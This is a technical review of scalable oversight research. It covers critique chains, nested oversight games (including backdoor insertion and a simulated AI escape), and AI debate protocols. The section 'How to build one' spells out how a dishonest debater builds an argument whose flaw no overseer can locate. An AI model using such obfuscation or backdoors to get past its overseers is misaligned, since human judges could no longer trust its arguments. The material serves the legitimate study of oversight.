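| English, smaller model | 34.38% | 52.34% | 59.38% | 67.19% | 64.06% |
| English, larger model | 34.38% | 65.62% | 67.19% | 64.06% | 71.88% |

In the first row, 46.09% is the AI's accuracy, while 53.12% and 56.25% are people's. People working alone got 28 of the 64 questions right. They got 34 right with the AI's answers, 36 with its critiques as well, and 35 with another level of critique. People did add something, since the AI's own critiques were right only 47.66% of the time. But the difference between 53.12% and 56.25% is two questions, and with 64 questions the standard error of each figure is about six points. The extra level of critique lowered accuracy in three of the four rows.

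The researchers also removed every question that the AI always got right or always got wrong. The AI's critiques would be least likely to help on the questions it always got wrong. People generally felt more confident at higher levels, which Wen, Lou and colleagues take as a sign that the task was getting easier. This is weak evidence, because Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people who researched an AI's answers online grew more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

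When models did all the work, higher-level critiques mostly failed to beat the original answers. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model picked the right one 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right one in 1.1% of cases, and the next two levels did hardly any better. These were small models not trained for the task, and the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* suggests that training can make a large difference. Still, the results show that extra levels can add almost nothing once an error is in everything the next critic reads.

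### Chains of overseers

A chain can also run through AI systems of increasing ability, with people overseeing the first, the first overseeing a slightly stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and tried to estimate how often it would work. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an adversary trying to get past it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which the overseer's chance of winning is

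1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

For each game, they plotted the models' ratings as overseer and as adversary against their Chatbot Arena ratings, a measure of general ability based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers. They expected each curve to be flat for models too weak to play, to rise in a straight line, and to flatten again once models played perfectly. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the four oversight games, they used the fitted curves to estimate the chance of success when the final AI's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. Under the Elo formula, a 400-point gap means the stronger side would win about ten times in eleven.

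| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden harmful behaviour in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

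Debate looks far better than the rest mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker adversaries.

Each estimate assumes the best number of steps for that game. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose ability helps both sides equally, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an adversary of the same general ability. By the formula in Engels and colleagues, covering a 400-point gap in general ability in one step works 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each works 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed 52% of the time. If the overseer has no such advantage, a single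 step is the best way to cover the same 400-point gap, but it works only 9% of the time.

The 400-point figures are extrapolations, because the models tested covered a range of only 274 points. The researchers played single games and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent, rather than running a chain. They accept that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. The researchers prompted the adversaries to misbehave, and the debaters had no chance to work together against the judge.

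The calculation also assumes that an AI that has lost one game can be trusted to oversee the next. Catching a backdoor in a program doesn't show that the AI that wrote it will review a stronger model's code honestly. A real chain of overseers would need a training step between games that makes the AI an honest reviewer.

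## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw?

In the debate over the 99 papers, Bob always knew which half of the list to dispute, because he had read every paper. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often argue in a way that leaves the honest debater knowing the conclusion is false but unable to tell which part of the argument to attack.

### Debates between people

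They discovered this in the debates about physics puzzles that had led them to cross-examination. Their first judges, recruited online, often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly. To find careful judges, the team then accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test. The judges also had to get at least one question wrong on an easy physics quiz, so that they were unlikely to solve the puzzle alone. Another person, who never saw the debate, answered the debaters' questions about what the puzzle meant, to keep them from arguing about its wording.

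The dishonest debaters kept finding new tricks, and the team kept changing the rules to stop them.

| Trick | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides state separate claims and objections, the next round takes up one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate |
| Making claims that are all true but misleading together | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer, instead of disputing one of them |
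| Switching between two meanings of a term | Cross-examination of a copy (or a teammate) who doesn't know which part is under attack |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing what to debate next costs a debater a little of their score |
| Overstating how certain a claim is | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning as often as possible |

The last rule is needed because exaggeration usually makes a debater look better. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. In 98 cases out of 100, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. The rule scores debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Compared with the honest debater, the exaggerator then scores about 0.02 points higher when the claim is true and about 5.3 points lower when it is false, so exaggerating lowers a debater's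 average score.

None of these rules stopped the obfuscated argument.

### An argument with a flaw that nobody can locate

An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can feasibly find the flaw. In Barnes and Christiano's definition, a few false steps make the argument invalid, and the argument is so long that an ordinary search is unlikely to find any of them. The honest debater can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being false.

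They also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that, if his own case had a flaw, his opponent could have pointed to it. Otherwise, the opponent's failure to do so would count in the honest debater's favour.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and needs to check 500 for an even chance. Halving the argument, as in the debate over the papers, doesn't help, because Bob would have to guess the right half ten times in a row, which he would manage about once in 1,000 debates. If the judge started out thinking it 50% likely that the argument had such a flaw, checking ten steps and finding nothing wrong would lower that only to 49.7%.

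### The prime-factor example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A simple calculation can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. For example, if 221 were prime, dividing 2^220 by 221 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 16, so 221 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 13 and 17.

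Now suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. She divides the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 ranges, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain a prime factor, and claims that none of them does. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows this, but he can't say which one without knowing roughly where the factor is. If he could always tell which half of a range contained it, he could keep halving until he found it.

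Bob can argue in turn that a certain test shows the number isn't prime, and that a proof shows the test is reliable. Alice can give the same answer he gave her, that some step of the proof must be wrong but she doesn't know which.

The example assumes that nobody can factor the number, which became a weaker assumption in 2026. In September an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-2048 was still out of reach for conventional computers. In November Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

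In *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, Rousseau (2026) also gave a computer-checked proof that a method without any randomness can factor *N* in fewer steps than any fixed root of *N*, such as its hundredth root, once *N* is large enough. The methods used in practice already seem to be about this fast, and the result is weaker than factoring in polynomial time. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies supported a faster move to post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace systems such as RSA that depend on factoring being hard. It is therefore safest to treat the difficulty of factoring as an assumption of the example.

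The wider problem doesn't depend on factoring. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to make a real debate fail, because Bob could explain to the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring. They were more worried by their debaters' arguments about physics.

### How to build one

The recipe starts with an answer that Alice has to defend, whether or not it is true. She picks a related claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer were wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. She asserts the claim, argues that her answer follows from it, and then defends both the claim and the inference in the same way. After many rounds, she has either arrived at something true or collected so many useful false assumptions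 that she can defend almost anything.

A formal logic version of the problem shows why the error is so hard to find. Alice wants to defend a false statement F, so she picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Her first claim is false if A is false, and her second is false if A is true, because F is false. Bob knows that one of the two claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing whether A is true.

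She then splits each claim again, using two more statements, B and C, that are equally uncertain. The arrow below means "if … then", and an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

| If in fact | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
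| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each of the four claims now has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and each has less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

### Why an honest argument looks almost the same

The judge could reject any long argument that might contain an unlocated flaw, but debate would then lose completeness. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right, so a dishonest critic could defeat them by saying there must be a mistake somewhere.

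In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says can be trusted and the other says probably contains an error. Every step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be right if it is obfuscated.

Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of their physics answers. One argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask. They expected the honest debater to lose on one claim in the other argument.

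An honest argument may not even resemble the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, because experts often rely on shortcuts that a judge has no reason to trust. In a discussion of the work, Barnes gave the example of an experienced physicist who feels that one approach is clean and another will get messy. That feeling may be good evidence that Alice's argument is suspicious, but the physicist can't easily turn it into steps a judge could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they could establish to that standard in an argument a layperson could follow.

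The evidence for this is fairly informal. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was less clear that these arguments helped a liar much in free-form debates, where a liar has plenty of other tricks. But Barnes suggested that people may not be naturally good at the strategy and that AI models could be better at it.

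### What debaters with limited power can establish

The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. With that much power, Bob can factor RSA-2048 or settle A and go straight to the false step. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AIs could do something similar by using learned concepts to find their way through enormous arguments. They concluded that this was too optimistic, so they expect debaters with limited computing power to reach only the class MA.

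MA is named after Merlin, a wizard who supplies a written proof, and Arthur, a king who checks it in polynomial time and may use random numbers. A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if Arthur accepts some proof with probability above two thirds when the answer is yes, and accepts every proof with probability below one third when the answer is no. The proof has to be short enough to write out, whereas the 2018 theorem covers arguments with exponentially many steps, such as a count of the primes among 10^301 numbers.

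Suppose the honest debater can be sure of finding a flaw only by going through the whole argument. The argument must then be short enough for him to do so, which means an AI could also write it out, and this is why the limit falls there. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's work suggested having each debater write out a full argument at the start and letting the opponent quote from it. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how they would run debates in practice, but the method doesn't get beyond MA.

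Barnes and Christiano also consider arguments that remain valid unless many steps are false, because random checks are much more likely to find a flaw when there are many. But they believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either short or robust enough. Iterated amplification faces the same difficulty. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and Barnes said that people can't always tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

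### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the first formal answer. They call their method doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power.

The debate is about whether an AI followed a fixed set of instructions correctly. Some instructions are mechanical and others call for human judgement. In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, provides a written record of the steps, and the other, Bob, picks one step for the judge to check. If following the instructions takes *T* steps, the honest debater can always win with work proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge needs at most one human judgement, however large *T* is.

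Alice can't use the prime-factor trick because she no longer chooses how to split the argument. If the instructions are to run a particular test for primes, she has to write out the steps of that test. If her record ends in the wrong answer, at least one step doesn't follow from earlier ones, and Bob can find it by doing the test himself. Alice's extra computing power doesn't help, because Bob only has to check what she wrote down.

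The method also covers tasks where Alice proposes her own solution, such as a research plan with a justification for each step. The instructions then describe how to check her proposal. This extends the theorem to problems in MA, the same class Barnes and Christiano arrived at, except that the checking can now include human judgement. Debate saves almost all of the human work here, but it doesn't let the judge handle problems outside MA.

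### When people disagree

Human judgements vary, so a second theorem treats each one as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. She predicts that three quarters of people would say a particular study has such a flaw. Alice and Bob then jointly draw a random number to decide whether to record a yes or a no, using a method that neither can rig. If Bob objects to her prediction, the judge asks many people and checks whether the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

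For this to work, small errors in the predictions must not change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If every prediction is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer may change by at most about *K* times that amount. Averaging many yes-or-no answers meets this requirement, but checking whether the number of yes answers is odd does not, because changing one answer changes the result.

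The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the task. Even so, with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol come to about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. This figure probably reflects the looseness of the proof more than what a real debate would need, and the version the researchers checked by computer uses different constants. The theorem also guarantees only that a correct answer wins at least 60% of the time and a wrong one at most 40%. Taking the majority of about 65 independent debates would raise the 60% to about 95%, but might require 65 times as many human answers.

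### The price of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate works only if an AI can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. An AI may have learned a shortcut that people can't check, and replacing it with checkable steps may make the argument far too long. Suppose the AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument then has a million steps, even though the judge will look at only one. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

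Writing out only the disputed part of an argument saves work, but Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that it brings back the problem of flaws neither debater can find. Suppose Alice gives her 1,000 steps, Bob chooses one, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. Some of her steps may be claims that neither debater can settle, such as whether there is a prime factor in a given range. Bob then doesn't know which step to choose, and checking them all would cancel the saving.

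The researchers considered letting Bob show that Alice was claiming knowledge she didn't have. He could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the result had factors in various ranges. If the copy said no for a range that contained one, Bob could prove it wrong by producing the factor. But Alice could avoid being caught by admitting that she didn't know, and one of the researchers said they had no useful way to formalise the assumption that the test question and the real one were equally hard.

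For some problems, Bob can't set the trap. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number that is practically impossible to predict without running the function. If the problem is to find an input that produces one fixed number, Bob can't make up an example with a known answer, because finding any answer is as hard as the original problem. If the target number can vary, he can choose an input first and use whatever number it produces. Brown-Cohen and Irving couldn't say exactly which problems allow such traps, and they later worked with Piliouras on a different approach, prover-estimator debate.

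## Which arguments can be checked without locating the flaw?

In the debates described so far, Bob wins by pointing to the part of Alice's argument that is wrong, but in prover-estimator debate he doesn't have to. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice gains only if she can show where one of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction. She can't do this if neither of them can locate the flaw in her argument.

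*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are. A reviewer can still judge that any given line is probably fine even though the function as a whole probably has bugs.

### How a round works

The debate opens with Alice's answer to a yes-or-no question and Bob's probability that the answer is yes. Each round then runs as follows.

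1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The system works out what these new probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
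5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. Bob gives her claim a probability of zero and each range a 99.9% chance of being free of factors. These figures are consistent because he also says that exactly one range contains a factor. If he treated the ranges as independent, the chance that all 1,000 were free of factors would be 37%, which contradicts his zero, and Alice could gain from the contradiction. Alice must now pick a range and say whether 99.9% is too high or too low. For simplicity, suppose the judge could check any one range. If Alice says Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.001 points for 999 of the ranges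 and loses 0.999 for the other, so her average gain is zero. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

### Why Bob can't simply doubt everything

Bob could try to win by giving low probabilities to true claims. To prevent this, the stakes grow each round by a factor of ρ, which also limits how delicate Alice's argument can be.

This example reuses the review of 99 papers, with a single split and ρ set to 4. Alice first receives 1/16 of a point times the probability that Bob gives to her answer. The stakes are then a quarter of a point when she splits the claim and a full point when the judge decides. The table shows her average score if she counts 66 supporting papers and says that the conclusion holds.

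| Situation | Opening payment | From the split | From the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is right, Bob says 100% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Alice is right, Bob says 20% and sticks to it | 0.0125 | 0 | at least 0.2 | at least 0.2125 |
| Alice is right, Bob says 20%, then judges the papers honestly | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Alice is wrong, neither knows which entries are false, Bob's probabilities are sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

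To stick to 20%, Bob has to say there is an 80% chance that at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the conclusion. He must then give some paper an 80% or lower chance of supporting it, and Alice picks that one. If he judges the papers honestly instead, he contradicts his opening figure. Either way, Alice earns more than three times what she would have earned against an honest Bob.

### Stability

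This works only if Bob can't deny a true conclusion while being almost right about every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

With 66 supporting papers, Bob can lie best when 17 of them are wrong and he doesn't know which. The conclusion is then certainly false, but each paper has a 26% chance of being wrong, which is a large error for Alice to expose. The ratio of 66 to 17 is about 3.9, so the split is stable for ρ = 4.

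When Alice counts only 50 supporting papers, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each paper a 98% chance of supporting the conclusion, but gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being true. If Alice's count is right, Bob is lying, and she can gain only 0.02 points from the lie, less than a third of the 0.0625 she should have earned. If one of the 50 really is wrong and nobody knows which, an honest Bob gives the same figures.

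The protocol can't distinguish these two cases, and it rejects both. Without stability, a truthful Alice may fail to earn her reward, so the protocol needs stability to be useful. Soundness doesn't require stability, because a delicate argument gives a dishonest Alice no extra way to win.

The definition changed in July 2026, after Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. The original definition limited the error in Bob's probability for each subclaim *given the answers to the earlier ones*. By that standard, the lie about the 50 papers contains a huge error, because once 49 papers have turned out to be right, Bob must say the fiftieth is certainly wrong. The corrected definition uses each paper's overall probability, which is off by only two points, so the split counts as unstable.

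### The two halves of the theorem

Suppose a debate has *d* rounds of splitting. The completeness half of the theorem says that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can earn at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. In the table, this is the 0.0625.

The soundness half says that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average earnings to

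(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as the designers like if Bob does enough work. In the example, an Alice who is right about 90% of the questions can earn little more than 0.056 points per debate, so she does better by being right about all of them. Nothing in this half requires her argument to be stable, or her subclaims to be ones that either debater can answer.

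Bob's reply uses Alice's abilities. The proof describes a procedure that starts by giving every set of answers the same probability. Each step finds a way Alice could tell Bob's probabilities from the truth and corrects them, until she can't tell the difference. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the correct answers at every step. The proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists and isn't too large. Training would have to find that strategy some other way.

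Whether Bob's strategy is "not too large" also depends on the number of subclaims, *q*, because the limit on its size grows with 2^(3q). This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about 10^89 for 99. Bob might manage with a much smaller strategy, but the theorem is practical only for splits into a handful of parts, so the 99 papers are a better example of stability than of a debate that anyone could train this way.

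Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving said the two should be the same model or similar models, as in the 2018 proposal. A reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about a judge with a systematic bias. If the judge's answers contradict each other, Bob has to contradict either the judge or himself, and Alice can gain from either. Irving agreed that biased judges are a big issue.

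### Pooling evidence

Researchers do not yet know whether most true claims have stable arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving partly answered this question by proving that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim. Their result is based on majority voting, a method of correcting errors that goes back to John von Neumann.

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps, and each piece of evidence has a 5% chance of being misleading. With one piece per step, the chance that at least one step is wrong is 40%. With five independent pieces per step and a majority vote, the chance falls to about 1.2%. But if the five pieces for each step all come from the same flawed dataset, they are wrong together and the chance is 40% again.

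A judge could read each of the five papers, agree with everything Alice says about them, and still accept a false conclusion. So an argument that gets its stability by pooling evidence is safe only if the evidence is independent, even though soundness doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* formalises the difficulty, though its author doesn't work on debate and hadn't had the post checked by anyone who does.

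The 2026 revision leaves this construction out, and under the corrected definition pooling would not make the ten-step argument stable. Bob could claim that three of the five pieces of evidence for one step are wrong, but that he doesn't know which step. Each of the 50 pieces would then have only a 6% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would certainly be false. Without pooling, the same kind of lie would need a 10% chance of error on each step, so pooling slightly lowers the chance of error that Bob has to claim.

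### Barnes's reply

Barnes, who had identified obfuscated arguments in work with Christiano, praised the mathematics of the 2025 paper but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of the problem. Barnes had always considered the problem one of completeness, because it is difficult to accept honest arguments that are long and depend on every step. The new protocol rejects such arguments because they aren't stable. In the prime-factor example, it defeats Alice's false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, but it would also reject a long, correct proof that Bob's test for primes is reliable.

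Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, asked whether the result should matter to people who hadn't already framed the problem this way. One reason to think it should is that rejecting every suspicious argument would exclude all long arguments, while prover-estimator debate accepts the stable ones without requiring Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw.

One of the two broad hopes Barnes described is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short and stable argument for what they know. The people in the physics debates, for instance, might have used more independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find. An AI that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples may translate a sentence correctly but have no short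 argument that the translation is right.

The other hope is a protocol that can detect when the debaters would be able to tell where an argument was wrong. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma (an intermediate result in a proof) is true, even if a full proof would be long. In such cases a long, delicate argument might deserve trust, because an opponent would have found any flaw. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this kind of evidence.

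Irving agreed with Barnes and wanted datasets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, because later experiments had been too small to detect them. Pfau suggested questions such as whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with a judge who can't see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence would look like in that case.

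### Checking at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob doesn't estimate anything. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the conclusion holds if a majority of the papers support it". Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. She loses at once if her answers don't lead to her conclusion under the rule, or if the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the rule and her answers. The debate then repeats on that subclaim, and so on, until it reaches one the judge can settle directly.

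Bob's calculation also defines ρ exactly. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights across all subclaims is ρ, the fractional block sensitivity of the conclusion. If 66 of 99 papers are said to support a majority verdict, at least 17 of those 66 entries must be false to overturn it, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17. The other 33 papers get zero weight because errors there could only strengthen Alice's case. The 2026 revision of prover-estimator debate shows that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

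The proof that Bob can catch a lie starts by supposing that Alice's conclusion is false. The rule gives the right conclusion when all her answers about the subclaims are true, so at least one of them must be false. Correcting every false answer would overturn her conclusion, so the false answers have a combined weight of at least 1. Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weight, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to ρ, so he picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If he does, the next round starts from another false claim and the same reasoning applies, so after *d* rounds the judge faces a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d.

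| Alice's claim about the 99 papers | Fewest false entries needed | ρ | Smallest chance that one check finds a false entry | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support it and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 59 |
| 50 support it and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 2% | 125,000 |
| 99 support it and all are needed | 1 | 99 | 1% | 970,299 |

The last column matters when claims about a paper each split into 99 further claims, over three levels, which gives 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of reaching a false claim. Running the debate about 190 times gives a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once.

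The weights can differ. Suppose the conclusion also requires the list of 99 papers to be complete. A single lie about completeness would overturn the conclusion, so that claim gets a weight of 1 and the 66 papers share the remaining 3.9. Bob then asks about completeness roughly one time in five. Chen and colleagues rely on a similar condition, with equal weights, in some of their methods for checking a single AI without an opponent.

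Bob doesn't need to know anything about the subject to do this. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, so it doesn't matter if some questions are too hard for him to answer. But the rule for combining the subclaims has to be right. One trick in the physics debates was to make claims that were each true but misleading together, and random checks of those claims would find nothing wrong.

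A low ρ in each round isn't enough either. In the logic example, Alice splits a false statement F into "A" and "if A, then F". Both must hold, so ρ is only 2, which would pass a limit of 4. But after ten rounds, Bob's chance of reaching the one false claim is 1 in 1,024, the same as if he had picked one of the 1,024 claims at random. The protocol saves work only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims. Even with a limit of 4, the number of repetitions passes a million by the tenth round.

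The proof also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. A truthful Alice then wins every debate, so one loss shows that she lied. If the judge got 1% of the final questions wrong at random, a truthful Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. The judge could look at how often she loses, but if each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a lie, a truthful Alice would lose 1% of debates and a lying Alice about 2.5%. Telling those rates apart would take many more debates.

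### What each guarantee promises

Prover-estimator debate gives a guarantee on average over a set of questions. If training succeeds, Alice answers all but a small share of them correctly, but her errors could be concentrated in one kind of question. The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a guarantee for each question separately. This difference matters most when someone uses a debate to check a single output, such as one review, rather than to train a model.

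The two protocols also require different things of the players. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob chooses the best reply to it. However Alice lies, Bob has a reply that makes the lie unprofitable, but that reply depends on how she lies, so he may have to learn a new one if she changes her approach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he always has a good reply to her current strategy.

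Li and colleagues describe honesty in their protocol as a dominant strategy, one that a player can follow without knowing what the other will do. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins against any Bob. Bob's calculated checks work against any liar, though a Bob who knows which paper is false can do better by naming it. They expect this to make training more stable and tractable, but their paper contains no experiments.

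In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used questions about long reading passages and open Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models served in place of the judge, deciding the final claims by majority vote. In every iteration, the researchers trained the estimator to match these models' verdicts. In every fifth iteration, they also trained the prover to earn more reward.

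Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days.

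Guan and Hou think the problem lies in how models learn, not just in their size, since a good equilibrium may exist without training ever reaching it. Their experiment can't settle this because the smallest prover barely changed during training and never played the game well enough to show where the incentives would lead. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory and that they didn't test obfuscated arguments, which would require deeper debates than they had the resources to run. The experiment does show that small models can fail at splitting a claim sensibly and estimating probabilities, the basic skills the protocol assumes.

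### The cost to delicate arguments

Both protocols reject some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion and Alice reports this correctly, she still loses under a limit of 4. Li and colleagues defend this as natural when people have to judge the parts, because an argument that one misjudged paper can overturn deserves suspicion. This seems right for a summary of scientific evidence, since a bare majority of papers is weak evidence and a reader loses little by not relying on it.

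This limitation is more serious for claims that something has no faults. The claim that a program contains no backdoor is false if even one function contains one, so an argument that checks the functions one at a time has a ρ equal to the number of functions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could offer thorough tests instead, so that the argument doesn't depend on any single test. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should reward her for finding it. But a backdoor may respond only to an input that no test includes, in which case passing many tests is poor evidence that the code has no backdoor.

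Li and colleagues prove that, for a given way of splitting a claim, no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. There may be a way around this limit for mathematical subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language where a computer can check every step, and using debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Neither method would suit a long argument that depends on a human judgement at every step.

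## What can no method verify through a limited view?

In every method so far, the judge sees only a small part of the work, such as one paper out of 99. Researchers have proved that no judge can check certain claims this way. Most of their proofs compare two situations that look the same to the judge, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. A judge who accepts the true claim must therefore also accept the false one. The limit may be the number of questions the judge can ask, how much of the debate the judge reads, which differences the judge can perceive, or the AI's need to keep something secret.

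### Few questions to human judgement

When a single AI claims that 99 papers all support a conclusion, a judge who can't read them all may miss one that doesn't. Questioning the AI doesn't help, because a dishonest AI can give the same answers an honest one would give if all 99 papers did support it.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this idea in the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle's answers are random but a repeated question always gets the same answer. For any length *t*, there is a computation of about *t* steps that a verifier can't reliably check without asking the oracle a number of questions proportional to *t*. This holds even if the verifier can question the AI at length and take far more time than the computation took.

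The proof uses a computation whose result changes if any one of *t* oracle answers changes. An honest AI convinces the verifier that the result is right. If one answer then changes, the original result becomes wrong, but a dishonest AI can run a copy of the honest one and give it the old answer. The verifier then receives the same messages as before, and the oracle gives it the same replies unless it asks about the changed answer.

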